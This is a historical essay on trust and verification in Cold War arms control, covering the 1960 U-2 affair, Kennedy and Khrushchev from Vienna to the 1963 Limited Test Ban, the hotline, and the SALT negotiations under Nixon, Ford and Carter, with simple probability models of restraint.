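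Whatever Khrushchev felt in private about American spying, he had tolerated it while it stayed secret, which is a stronger reason to doubt that the May flight itself was the betrayal. Soviet radar had tracked U-2s for years, so he knew about the programme while he was at Camp David. He also knew that another U-2 had crossed the country on 9 April 1960, and he told Thompson that "some scatterbrains" had failed to shoot it down. He made no public protest and went on preparing for Paris.

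Khrushchev also had little to gain in Paris. The British and French were inclined to negotiate over Berlin, but the Americans, supported by Adenauer, were not, and the three governments had agreed to refuse any plan with a deadline for changing the city's status. Soviet intelligence had obtained papers on the Western preparations, which indicated that Eisenhower had nothing new to say on Germany. Even before the flight, Khrushchev had other reasons to lower his hopes. In February Eisenhower had suggested sharing nuclear secrets more freely with allies, which Khrushchev saw as a risk that West Germany would get nuclear weapons. In the spring de Gaulle had told him that there was no hurry over a German peace treaty.

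The CIA's official history *The Berlin Crisis* concludes that Khrushchev used the U-2 shoot-down as a pretext to escape a humiliation over Berlin and to wait for new leaders in Washington and perhaps Bonn. His behaviour afterwards fits this. The CIA's *Khrushchev's Strategy on Berlin*, written in August 1960, describes early Soviet reassurances that Moscow would not worsen the situation in Berlin before another summit. Khrushchev expected that summit in six to eight months, when Eisenhower would be leaving office or gone. According to the Reagan Library study, American participants in Paris also came to think that the shoot-down had been a pretext, but this conclusion was convenient for them, and the State Department historians did not examine the Soviet side.

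Khrushchev probably expected little from Paris but was still willing to go, and changed his mind when Eisenhower claimed the flights as his own policy. The pretext theory does not easily explain why he first tried to excuse Eisenhower, since a leader looking only for a reason to stay at home would have blamed the president at once. Frederick Kempe, a journalist who wrote a history of the next Berlin crisis, also thinks Khrushchev decided to sabotage the summit several days after the incident.

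Khrushchev's critics could now use the incident against him. Kempe recounts in *Berlin 1961* that Mao Zedong condemned his courtship of the Americans as a "communist betrayal", and that party officials and senior officers attacked his cuts to the army. In 1969 Khrushchev told a visiting American doctor that after the U-2 he "was no longer in full control". He said this nine years later, after his colleagues had forced him out, and he may have dated the start of his troubles to an event he could blame on someone else. The presence of Rodion Malinovsky, the defence minister, beside him at the meeting with de Gaulle is weak evidence of military pressure, because Malinovsky made one recorded remark and had an obvious reason to attend a discussion of an air intrusion.

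The betrayal theory would partly predict this kind of political pressure. The officers who disliked the troop cuts would have done so without the U-2 flight, and China's quarrel with Moscow was older than the flight. But the flight gave both an argument against Khrushchev that would have been weaker if he had never praised Eisenhower. Public humiliation wrecked the summit, at a time when Khrushchev had no prospect of a Berlin agreement that would have made it worth bearing. Personal hurt probably did not wreck the summit by itself.

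### What a leader risks by vouching for a rival

The earlier model of restraint can show why vouching for a rival matters. Without verification, a leader who loses 5 if the rival exploits him should hold back only if he thinks the rival is at least 86 per cent likely to do the same. Suppose he has also told his party, his generals and his allies that the rival is a decent man. If the rival then cheats, the leader loses some authority at home as well as the advantage to the other country, so put the loss at 8. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is now worth 3*p* − 8(1 − *p*), or 11*p* − 8, and racing is still worth *p* + 1. He should hold back only if *p* is at least 0.9.

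So rapport can raise both a leader's confidence in a rival and the confidence he needs. The first effect may be larger while nothing goes wrong. When a deception comes to light, his confidence falls but his past endorsement of the rival remains on record, and he may have to be harsher than a leader who had promised nothing. Khrushchev told de Gaulle that if he negotiated while the threat of further flights stood, the Soviet government would lose the respect and trust of its people.

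A leader who has vouched for another also has a reason to overlook the other's deception or blame it on someone else, as Khrushchev did in early May. A false denial by Eisenhower might have done less damage to the summit than his admission. Even in September, Thompson seems to have seen some use in a denial. He told Khrushchev that, as far as he understood, Eisenhower had definitely not known about the flight. Eisenhower had known, though Thompson may not have been aware of that.

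### What agreement was within reach?

Eisenhower did not expect much from the summit even before the U-2 flight. On 27 April he said that the most he could hope for was "ease of tension" and some sign that the two sides were coming closer, according to *U-2 Incident Wrecks Paris Summit Meeting*. Nobody had a proposal on Berlin that both sides could accept. The Western governments saw Khrushchev's plan for complete disarmament as propaganda and intended to offer a series of limited steps instead.

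Nuclear testing was the exception. Eisenhower told senators on 11 May that he expected no major breakthrough but hoped for progress on inspections and underground explosions, according to a memorandum held by the Eisenhower Foundation. The leaders might have agreed on the length of the moratorium or the number of inspections, and told their negotiators in Geneva to draft a treaty on that basis. A finished treaty in 1960 was much less likely, because two-thirds of the Senate would have had to approve it in an election year, and parts of the American government doubted that anyone could detect cheating below the threshold.

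The test ban talks continued after the summit. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on a National Security Council meeting of 24 May quotes Herter as saying that the scientists in Geneva were continuing "without interruption", and he wanted the negotiations to go on too. A narrower test ban followed three years later, under a different president. The State Department historians found that none of the main American-Soviet agreements made between 1955 and 1967 began or ended at a summit, so the two countries may have lost some momentum in Paris, but probably not a treaty they were about to sign.

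### An inspection that nobody had agreed to

The U-2 carried out the kind of inspection that arms control would have required. Eisenhower believed no disarmament plan was credible unless each side could inspect the other. At the Geneva summit of 1955 he proposed "Open Skies", under which the two countries would exchange blueprints of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. The Soviet delegation objected that this would legitimise spying. A year later the United States began using the U-2 to take the photographs without permission, and it revived the Open Skies proposal before the Paris summit.

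De Gaulle told Khrushchev that two countries with nuclear missiles would each want to know as much as possible about the other, and that this was "necessary and even inevitable". Khrushchev answered that there were limits and pointed to ambassadors as a legal way to gather information, but an ambassador could not count missiles at a closed test site.

The flights were also a clear case of the security dilemma. Americans used them to find out whether they were in danger, but the same photographs could have guided bombers to Soviet targets. In their September conversation, Thompson told Khrushchev that each side thought its own measures were defensive and the other's threatening, and that he saw no way out of this "vicious circle". Khrushchev asked in reply what the Soviet Union had done to prevent better relations. He said the flights might help American defence but violated Soviet security,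 and asked what would happen if he fired unarmed missiles at the United States for target practice. In Wheeler's theory, trust requires both leaders to see that their own side may be frightening the other, and Khrushchev gave little sign of seeing this here.

In August 1960, three months after the summit, an American satellite returned its first photographs of the Soviet Union. It photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined, and it carried no pilot who could be captured. Twelve years later, in the first SALT agreements, the two governments agreed not to interfere with the satellites each used to check the other's compliance.

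## Kennedy and Khrushchev: from the Vienna summit to the 1963 test ban

John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev held only one summit, in Vienna on 3 and 4 June 1961, and it went badly. Two years later their governments signed the first treaty to limit nuclear testing. This suggests that rival leaders can reach an agreement without first bonding in person.

### Two days in Vienna

Kennedy wanted the meeting partly to show that he was tough. He said privately that he could not do this through messages and would have to let Khrushchev "see who he's dealing with", according to the Reagan Library's study of summits. But in April 1961, after he had proposed the meeting, US-backed Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs and failed to overthrow Fidel Castro. Kennedy arrived in Vienna soon after this humiliation and in severe pain from a back injury.

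Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow, had advised Kennedy to play down ideology, and the State Department wanted him to leave the subject until the end of the first day. He began with it instead. He said the two countries had to avoid "miscalculation", meaning that neither should misjudge how the other would react. Khrushchev replied that the Americans seemed to want the Soviet Union "to sit like a schoolboy with its hands on the desk". Over the two days Kennedy admitted to a misjudgment over Cuba and to unwise policy in Laos, but Khrushchev made no similar admissions.

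They got no further on nuclear testing. Khrushchev wanted three-man inspection teams, with one member each from the West, the communist bloc and the neutral countries. Kennedy said the Senate would insist on nearly foolproof controls. Khrushchev answered that such controls would amount to espionage unless complete disarmament came with them.

Berlin was the most dangerous subject. Khrushchev said he would sign a peace treaty with East Germany, which in his view would end the Western powers' right of access to West Berlin. The American embassy in Bonn had wanted Kennedy to leave Khrushchev no room to back down, but Llewellyn Thompson, the ambassador in Moscow, had warned Kennedy against this, as the National Security Archive recounts. After lunch on the second day, Kennedy asked for a last private talk. According to the State Department's record, Khrushchev warned that "force would be met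 by force" and called his decision to sign in December irrevocable, and Kennedy remarked that it would be a cold winter.

Kennedy then told James Reston, a *New York Times* columnist, that the meeting had been the "roughest thing in my life". He said Khrushchev "just beat hell out of me" because the Bay of Pigs had convinced Khrushchev that Kennedy was inexperienced and had no guts. The University of Illinois Archives' *Washington Insider* gives Kennedy's words as "He savaged me." One of Kennedy's aides later claimed that this was partly a performance. The aide said Kennedy planned to give Reston a grim picture so that Americans would take the situation seriously, but privately thought Khrushchev was bluffing.

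Two days after the summit, Kennedy gave congressional leaders a calmer description. According to the State Department's record, he called Khrushchev very tough but not disagreeable or arrogant. But a close friend remembered Kennedy carrying the transcripts around for weeks and reading extracts aloud. Time's *Man Of The Year* reported that the first thing he did at the White House was ask how many Americans might die in a nuclear war, and that the answer was 70 million. He was probably shaken, and also willing to use his reaction politically.

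### Did Khrushchev think Kennedy was weak?

In August 1961 East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, and in 1962 Khrushchev put nuclear missiles in Cuba. The Atlantic Council presents both events as following from the Vienna summit, where Kennedy already feared that Khrushchev thought him weak and indecisive. Little, writing for History.com, describes how two historians disagree about the Wall. Frederick Kempe argues that Kennedy could have prevented it by being tougher in Vienna. Richard Reeves thinks that Kennedy had no wish to prevent it, because it gave both sides a way out of a worse confrontation.

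Much of the evidence that Khrushchev thought Kennedy was weak comes from Kennedy's own guesses. Bohlen believed that Kennedy's general ability had impressed Khrushchev, but Bohlen had helped prepare Kennedy for the meeting and may have been generous. In a public speech after the summit, preserved in a CIA translation, Khrushchev called the meeting a good opportunity for a first personal contact, but he could have said this out of politeness whatever he thought of Kennedy.

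Khrushchev also had reasons to act that did not depend on who was president. He had threatened the Western position in Berlin since 1958, when Eisenhower was in office, and skilled workers were leaving East Germany through the city. Shorter-range missiles in Cuba could make up for a Soviet shortage of long-range ones. These reasons explain why he wanted to act, but his belief that he could get away with it may have depended partly on his opinion of Kennedy. Kennedy (1962), in *Letter From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev, October 22, 1962*, wrote that his greatest concern had been that Moscow might not understand American "will and determination".

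It's also possible that Khrushchev read Kennedy fairly well. On the flight out of Vienna, Kennedy said it would be "particularly stupid" to risk a million American lives over access rights on a motorway, and that he would threaten nuclear war only if the freedom of all Western Europe was at stake. A wall that left West Berlin alone did not come close to that. Kennedy's guess that Khrushchev was bluffing was also a good one, since December passed without the peace treaty that Khrushchev had called irrevocable. Even if the two men learned something true about each other in Vienna, it did not make them less dangerous to each other.

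### Private letters and the missile crisis

The two leaders also wrote to each other privately. Pierre Salinger, Kennedy's press secretary, carried some of the secret letters, as he described in an interview held by the JFK Library. In *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (December 1961), Khrushchev called for relations based on reason and mutual respect.

The courtesy in these letters was a poor guide to what either side would do. On 1 September 1961, Khrushchev had broken the moratorium on nuclear tests, and the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. He then promised Kennedy that the Soviet Union would not put missiles in Cuba, but did so anyway. Simon and Simon (2020) argue in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* that this deception undermined trust in every diplomatic channel between the two men.

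In October 1962 American aircraft photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and for several days both governments thought war was close. Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and, secretly, to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev wrote that carrying out the agreement would show "whether it is possible to trust" in future disputes. Castro refused to admit inspectors, but American ships and aircraft watched the missiles leave, so the Americans did not have to take Khrushchev's word. Khrushchev did have to rely on Kennedy's word about Turkey, and the missiles there were gone by April 1963. This exchange is the best evidence that the two had begun to trust each other.

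### Three inspections or eight

The crisis made both leaders more eager to ban all nuclear tests, but they still could not agree on how to police a ban. Seismometers alone could not establish what had caused a suspicious tremor, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces how many yearly inspections on Soviet territory each side proposed. The United States first wanted about 20, then 12 to 20, then 8 to 10. The Soviet Union had usually offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and returned to two or three at the end of 1962.

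Khrushchev thought this last offer met the American demand. He wrote to Kennedy that Arthur Dean, an American negotiator, had told Vasily Kuznetsov, a deputy foreign minister, on 30 October that Washington would accept two to four inspections. Kennedy replied, in a letter published by the American Presidency Project, that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten. No American record of the conversation exists, but the interpreter supported Dean. Dean's own version, in the State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, was that Kuznetsov had raised the lower number by asking whether the Americans could accept two or three inspections. So the number probably did come up, and Kuznetsov may have mistaken a polite answer for a yes. He may also have reported what Khrushchev hoped to hear.

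An honest mistake had already caused suspicion in these talks. In 1959 American officials announced new data suggesting that underground tests were harder to identify than experts from both sides had agreed the year before. The Soviet delegation called this a diversion. The data were wrong because the US Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Its work was so secret that the error took years to come to light.

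The gap between three inspections and eight was a real one, as a rough calculation shows. The figure of 20 came from a plan to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors in the Soviet Union, which implies about 100 a year. By 1962 American researchers had found that there were fewer. Suppose there were 40, and that inspectors picked among them at random:

| Inspections a year | Chance of visiting any one secret test | Chance of visiting at least one of five |
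|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5% | 32% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 49% |
| 8 | 20% | 67% |

The last column is 1 − (1 − *q*)⁵, where *q* is the chance in the middle column. Real inspectors would do better than these figures, since spies and satellites could tell them where to look, but a visit might also find nothing. A cheat would probably escape a visit if there were three inspections, but probably not if there were eight. Kennedy privately authorised his negotiator, William Foster, to settle at five. When the two sides met in New York in January 1963, the Soviet negotiators would not go above three.

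Khrushchev objected more to having any inspectors at all than to their number. In March he told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one" and that the scientists who wanted inspections were helping to bring in spies. His suspicion had some basis. At a White House meeting in 1959, Eisenhower had privately valued inspection as a way to get "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union. Khrushchev later admitted another reason in his memoirs, writing that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Better rapport would not have helped with this, since even an honest inspector could have revealed the weakness.

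### A treaty that needed no inspectors

Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, met Khrushchev secretly several times from 1962 to try to get the two governments past the dispute over numbers. He also influenced the speech that Kennedy gave at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, which borrowed some of his phrases. Kennedy called for easing the Cold War and promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Khrushchev called the speech the "best speech by any president since Roosevelt".

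The promise was a fairly weak costly signal, because the United States could keep testing underground and could resume atmospheric tests as soon as any other country did. Kennedy probably took a larger risk by speaking warmly of peace while conservatives in both parties were attacking his test ban policy. The speech also announced talks that he, Khrushchev and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, had already arranged in private letters, so the talks did not result from the speech alone.

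On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, outer space and the oceans, but not underground. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, and the British envoy, Lord Hailsham, met him in Moscow on 15 July. They first raised a complete ban and suggested safeguards against spying. Khrushchev withdrew every concession he had made on inspection and said the safeguards reminded him of a cat promising to leave the bacon alone. They settled on the limited ban that day.

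Harriman, Hailsham and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, took less than two weeks to finish the text. They still disagreed mostly about the right to withdraw. Harriman wanted the clause to mention nuclear explosions by other countries, because the Senate would worry about Chinese tests. Gromyko refused any such wording. They compromised on a clause that let a country withdraw if "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty endangered its supreme interests. Khrushchev also wanted a non-aggression pact between the two alliances, but got only a mention of it in the communiqué.

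The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August 1963. The Senate approved it on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than the required two-thirds, and it came into force on 10 October. To win over the American military chiefs, Kennedy had promised to run a vigorous programme of underground tests, maintain strong weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests, and improve monitoring of other countries.

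The treaty worked because each side could check it from its own territory. An explosion in the open air sends pressure waves and radioactive debris across borders. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, American acoustic sensors picked up the first explosion almost at once. A country would also have gained little by cheating, since it could legally run many of the same tests underground. In the earlier model of restraint, if prompt detection cuts the loss from holding back alone from −5 to 0 and the other values stay the same, restraint is worth 3*p* and racing *p* + 1. Restraint is then the better choice for a leader who thinks the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to comply, compared with 86 per cent without verification.

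The treaty required little trust, but in return it limited little. It prevented most of the fallout, which the public had increasingly feared since 1954, when an American test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. But it did not stop the arms race, and as Burr and Montford point out, it made underground testing routine. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, even told the West German chancellor that the treaty would leave the United States with atomic technology that the Soviet Union could never obtain.

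### The hotline

In June 1963 the two governments also agreed to set up a direct link between Washington and Moscow. The hotline opened in August and carried typed messages, not voice calls. Officials had thought of the idea before the Cuban crisis. Three days after the Vienna summit, a State Department planner asked Bohlen whether Kennedy had raised it with Khrushchev, but Kennedy had not. During the crisis, ordinary messages moved so slowly that Khrushchev broadcast a reply to Kennedy over Radio Moscow.

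By the late 1960s both governments had faster ways to communicate, but their leaders still used the hotline in emergencies. Simon and Simon argue that they did so because it had become a symbol. A leader who uses it invites the other to act as if the two trusted each other for the length of the crisis. They expect this to work if both leaders see the situation as a crisis and keep the messages private between themselves. The hotline is most useful to leaders who do not already trust each other personally.

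Their clearest example is the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, barely had a relationship, and it had started badly in 1965, when the United States bombed North Vietnam while Kosygin was visiting Hanoi. They exchanged 19 hotline messages over the six days of the war. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, Johnson told Kosygin that he was sending forces to the scene only to investigate. Kosygin believed him and passed the assurance on to Egypt. But as Israel ignored one ceasefire after another, Kosygin used the hotline to warn of a clash that could lead to "a grave catastrophe".

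The study shows that leaders with no bond can take each other at their word for a few days. Whether the hotline was the reason is less clear. Both of the study's cases, the 1967 and 1973 wars, ended well, and Simon and Simon had few Soviet documents. They also accept that trusting someone and only acting as if you do produce the same behaviour. If so, two leaders who were afraid of a nuclear war might have sent the same messages without trusting each other.

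### Trust or a shared fear

Simon and Simon think that by December 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev trusted each other only in the narrow sense that each believed the other would not start a nuclear war on purpose. That belief could also have rested on interests, since neither man wanted to die. A better test of trust is whether either man accepted a risk that depended on the other's honesty. Khrushchev did so over the missiles in Turkey. The 1963 test ban did not require either man to take such a risk. A complete ban would have required it over inspection, and neither was willing.

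Fear does not explain the timing, however. The missile crisis was most frightening in October 1962, but the talks failed in January 1963, and Khrushchev went on rejecting a limited ban until late spring. The terms were not new either. Kennedy and Macmillan had proposed an atmospheric ban without inspectors in September 1961, which Khrushchev turned down within a week, and he also refused a similar one they offered in August 1962.

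The Soviet Union's quarrel with China was one thing that changed in 1963. Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow at the same time as Harriman, leading a Chinese delegation that attacked Soviet policy on a range of issues. Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted the treaty to isolate China, which was determined to test its own bomb. Kennedy also hoped to put pressure on China. He told Harriman to find out whether Moscow might consider joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme, but Khrushchev did not take up the hints.

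The quarrel with China probably did more than Kennedy's speech to make Khrushchev want a treaty that summer. The speech and the letters may have persuaded him that Kennedy would go through with one, and made it easier for him to defend the deal to other communists. Nobody can know whether the relationship would have supported a harder bargain, such as a complete ban with inspectors. The treaty remained in force after an assassin killed Kennedy in November 1963 and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power eleven months later.

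## Nixon, Brezhnev and Carter: the SALT agreements

The 1963 test ban left both countries free to build as many missiles as they liked. The first agreements to limit missiles came in May 1972, when Richard Nixon, the American president, and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet Communist Party leader, met in Moscow after two and a half years of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The two governments then worked on a second treaty, which the National Security Archive estimates was 95 per cent ready when Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977. Carter and Brezhnev did not sign it until June 1979, and the Senate never approved it. Brezhnev dealt with three presidents during these talks, so the talks show what can happen to a negotiation when only one side changes leaders.

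### The Kissinger-Dobrynin channel

Nixon dealt with Moscow mostly through Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, who secretly met and telephoned the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. State Department historians consider this "back channel" key to progress on Berlin, trade and strategic arms. Kissinger writes in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* that Nixon had little interest in the technical details of SALT. Dobrynin, for his part, carried out decisions that others made in Moscow. The closest working relationship of the period was therefore between an aide and an ambassador, and it was useful because each could reach his own leader.

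By January 1971 the official delegations were stuck. Moscow wanted to settle limits on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences first and discuss offensive missiles later, but Washington wanted to settle both together. As a compromise, Kissinger proposed to Dobrynin that the two sides negotiate an ABM agreement and that the Soviet Union stop adding intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) while talks on offensive weapons went on. The University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* explains that Nixon and Kissinger used this private channel partly to avoid the usual bargaining among American agencies, and did not tell senior officials about it. Records at the National Security Archive show that Kissinger even briefed Dobrynin on what not to tell William Rogers, the American secretary of state.

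In May the secrecy backfired. Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet delegate, talked to his American counterpart, Gerard Smith, for five hours on a boat trip and described much the same deal. Smith had never heard of it, so he thought it was a new Soviet proposal. In a telephone call that the State Department has published, Kissinger told Dobrynin that Nixon would see this as a deliberate attempt to bypass him. Dobrynin insisted that Semenov had no authority and was well known for talking for five hours about anything. For a few days it looked like bad faith, but it was probably confusion. The Soviet delegation apparently didn't know about the channel either, and Kissinger could not correct Smith without revealing it.

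Kissinger finally told Smith over breakfast on 19 May, the day before the two governments announced the deal. According to Smith's record, also published by the State Department, he called the drafting imprecise and refused to take responsibility for it, although he thought the outcome was good. Rogers heard from Nixon that day and was very upset that nobody had informed him earlier. The two sides had left one important point to an oral understanding. Kissinger wanted the text to say that they would "work on" the missile freeze alongside the ABM agreement, instead of only "discussing" it. Dobrynin warned that another change would mean a two-week delay in Moscow and suggested an oral note instead. Relying on an oral understanding did no lasting harm, since the two sides signed both agreements on the same day a year later.

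Other loose wording caused more trouble. In 1994 former American and Soviet officials met at Musgrove, a plantation in Georgia, to discuss the negotiations. Savranskaya and Welch transcribed the discussion in *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*. One American complained that agreements Kissinger had approved allowed a silo's dimensions to grow by a modest percentage, and that nobody had noticed the volume would grow about three times as much. (A silo 15 per cent larger in every direction holds 52 per cent more, because 1.15³ is about 1.52.) Another text mentioned air-to-surface missiles without making clear whether they included cruise missiles, small pilotless jets that carry a warhead. The two governments were still arguing about cruise missiles when Carter took office.

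### What the 1972 agreements limited

The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. With so few interceptors, neither side could stop a full-scale attack, so neither had to build more missiles to get through the other's defenses.

The five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of ICBM launchers. The United States had 1,054. It estimated that the Soviet Union had 1,618, according to a Pentagon paper that Connor (1976), in *SALT Compliance*, passed on with President Gerald Ford's approval. The Soviet Union could also have up to 950 launchers on 62 modern submarines, but had to dismantle older launchers to go above 740. The agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. Both countries were fitting missiles with MIRVs, multiple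 warheads that can each hit a different target, and the United States was well ahead.

The Americans also wanted to stop the Soviet Union from replacing its light ICBMs with much bigger ones, but the Soviet delegation refused to define a "heavy" missile. On the last day of the talks, the American delegation announced its own definition. The Soviet Union later deployed the SS-19, which was about 50 per cent larger by volume than the light missile before it, and the Americans had to concede that this did not break the rules. The official delegates had seen the gap and failed to close it, so the back channel was not to blame.

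### Checking by satellite and complaining in private

Neither agreement provided for on-site inspection. Each side relied on its national technical means, chiefly satellites, and promised not to interfere with the other's or impede verification through deliberate concealment.

The two governments set up the Standing Consultative Commission to handle disputes, and it met in Geneva at least twice a year from 1973. Each government sent a commissioner, and neither could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. The Commission gave each side a regular place to ask about suspicious activity and hear an explanation before accusing the other publicly, but it had no power to rule on who was right.

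One of the longest-running complaints was about the shelters American crews put over Minuteman missile silos while working on them. In the early 1970s the crews switched to prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet, roughly four times the size of the largest earlier ones, and Soviet satellites could not see underneath them. The Soviet government objected through diplomats in 1973 and took the matter to the Commission in January 1975. The Americans answered that the shelters only kept the weather off. According to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the United States cut the size of the shelters almost in half in early 1977, but the Soviet side said they still blocked the view. It later added that it could not tell silos with MIRVed missiles from those without. In May 1979 the Americans stopped using the shelters, and the second SALT treaty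 banned any that impeded verification.

The dispute about tents took six years, which is slow. But the Americans made their first concession in early 1977, just as relations between the two leaders were souring, and the Commission carried on under three presidents. Soviet conduct changed too. In 1976 the Soviets admitted that they had not finished dismantling 41 old launchers on time, and agreed not to start sea trials of new missile submarines until they had. The State Department wrote this account while it was asking the Senate to approve the new treaty, so it had a reason to make the Commission look effective. The Commission also depended on both governments wanting to use it. A 1983 press report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, describes Ronald Reagan's administration as reluctant to take its complaints there and willing to leak them instead.

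### Ford takes over from Nixon

Nixon resigned in August 1974 over the Watergate scandal. In memoirs excerpted in Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, Kissinger suggests that the talks had already suffered because the president was too weak to unite his government. Brezhnev had offered that year to accept a ceiling of 1,000 MIRVed missiles, which the Americans thought was too high. The second SALT treaty eventually allowed 1,200. Kissinger admits that he cannot prove a stronger president would have done better.

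The change of president did little damage to the negotiations. Brezhnev was eager to establish contact with Ford, according to the Reagan Library's *Ford and Brezhnev at Vladivostok, November 23-24, 1974*, and they met only five months after Brezhnev's last summit with Nixon. At Vladivostok they agreed that each side could have up to 2,400 strategic delivery vehicles (ICBM launchers, submarine missile launchers and heavy bombers), of which up to 1,320 could carry MIRVs. Ford and Brezhnev had no personal history, but Kissinger and Dobrynin were still in their posts, and the terms they had been discussing still stood.

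The agreement hurt Brezhnev at home, where his military disliked it. Satellites can't see how many warheads a missile carries, so the Soviets later offered to count toward the MIRV ceiling every missile of a type that had been tested with MIRVs, even once. This concession made the ceiling much easier to check. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, later said the decision had not been easy and depended on a settlement over cruise missiles, which the two sides did not reach. They also disagreed about the Backfire, a Soviet bomber that Moscow called medium-range and the Americans feared could reach the United States. Ford left office with the treaty unfinished.

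### Letters between Carter and Brezhnev

Carter and Brezhnev began writing to each other as soon as Carter took office, and the tone was friendly at first. In his February message (*Letter, President Carter to Secretary Brezhnev*, Carter, 1977), Carter wrote that he had grown up reading Russian classics and knew how much Soviet families had suffered in the war. He also raised the idea of sharp cuts in nuclear weapons, suggested leaving cruise missiles and the Backfire bomber for later, and said he would sometimes speak out about human rights. That month he wrote separately to Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and leading Soviet dissident.

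Brezhnev answered harshly. In *Letter, Secretary Brezhnev to President Carter* (1977), he said the terms agreed at Vladivostok depended on each other and that removing one would destroy the rest. He called deep cuts an attempt to gain one-sided advantage, because they would ignore British and French weapons and the American aircraft based near Soviet territory. He was offended that Carter had written to him and to a "renegade" at the same time. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, read the letter twice in front of Dobrynin. According to Dobrynin, Vance said Carter still took some international problems too lightly and needed this kind of letter.

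Carter replied on 4 March that he hoped neither of them would question the other's motives, and that reducing weapons was a matter of personal faith for him. He also pointed out that nobody had reached a final agreement on cruise missiles or the Backfire. Later that month, Vance and Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, suggested that a handwritten note might be a nice gesture, and Carter sent one. The note included all three points Brzezinski had drafted for him, according to the source notes in the U.S. State Department's *January–May 1977*. These attempts at rapport did not visibly change the Soviet position.

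### March 1977

Vance took two proposals to Moscow at the end of March. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Talks Between A.A.Gromyko and Cyrus Vance* (1977) gives the text of both. The preferred proposal called for deep cuts, limits on missile tests and a ban on new types of ICBM. The other kept the Vladivostok ceilings but left out cruise missiles and the Backfire. The table compares the deep-cuts proposal with what the two sides had agreed before and what they later signed.

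| | Vladivostok, 1974 | Deep-cuts proposal, March 1977 | SALT II, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic delivery vehicles | 2,400 | 1,800–2,000 | 2,400, falling to 2,250 |
| MIRVed missile launchers | 1,320 | 1,100–1,200 | 1,200 |
| MIRVed ICBMs | no separate limit | 550 | 820 |

The cuts would have fallen more heavily on the Soviet Union. The United States already had 550 MIRVed ICBMs and would have kept them all, though it would have given up a planned new missile, the MX. The Soviet Union relied much more on large land-based missiles and would have had to give up half of its roughly 300 largest.

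Gromyko told Vance that the two governments had spent years working out the Vladivostok terms, and asked whether the next American government would just as easily throw away whatever this one agreed. The question was reasonable whatever he thought of Carter. In the earlier model of restraint, *p* has to cover successors as well as the current leader. Suppose Brezhnev thought Carter was 90 per cent likely to keep an agreement and the next president 80 per cent likely to. The chance that both would is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 per cent. In the model, 72 per cent is enough with good verification, which lowered the threshold to two-thirds, but not without it.

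On 30 March Brezhnev rejected both proposals and made no counter-offer. Vance wrote in his memoirs that the vehemence of the rejection angered him. He then told the press that the talks had failed. David Aaron, who worked for Brzezinski, called that statement a mistake in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with David Aaron, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986).

### Why Brezhnev said no

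Carter gave two explanations for the rejection. A few days afterwards, he told reporters that the Soviet leaders were not ready for such a radical change, according to the American Presidency Project's *Secretary of State Vance's Meetings With Soviet Leaders* (1977). Ten years later, in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jimmy Carter, 1987* (1987), he said the main reason was the quarrel over human rights, which Brezhnev had taken as a political attack on his country. Dobrynin partly agreed at Musgrove, saying that the proposal itself angered people in Moscow less than the preceding weeks of American statements about dissidents.

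Carter and Brezhnev restarted the talks within two months of the failure in Moscow, though neither had come to like the other any better. Two of Vance's advisers, Leslie Gelb and William Hyland, worked out a three-part plan over lunch. A treaty would contain the core of the Vladivostok terms, a short-term protocol would deal with the hardest questions, such as cruise missiles, and a statement of principles would point towards the deeper cuts Carter wanted. In May, Vance and Gromyko agreed on a framework along these lines in Geneva. Dobrynin recalled that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, had not changed its mind about anything but was pragmatic, and that things would have been fine if Vance had brought this plan in the first place.

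Carter's departure from the Vladivostok terms best explains the Soviet rejection. The quarrel over human rights explains why it was so abrupt, and perhaps why the Soviets made no counter-offer. Gromyko later accepted that not making one had been a mistake. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, made the strongest objection to the Soviet case when he asked at Musgrove whether it was not naive to expect a new president to sign what the last one had failed to finish in two years. The Soviet government was also defending its own reading of Vladivostok, since Brezhnev rejected the milder American proposal too, even though it kept both ceilings.

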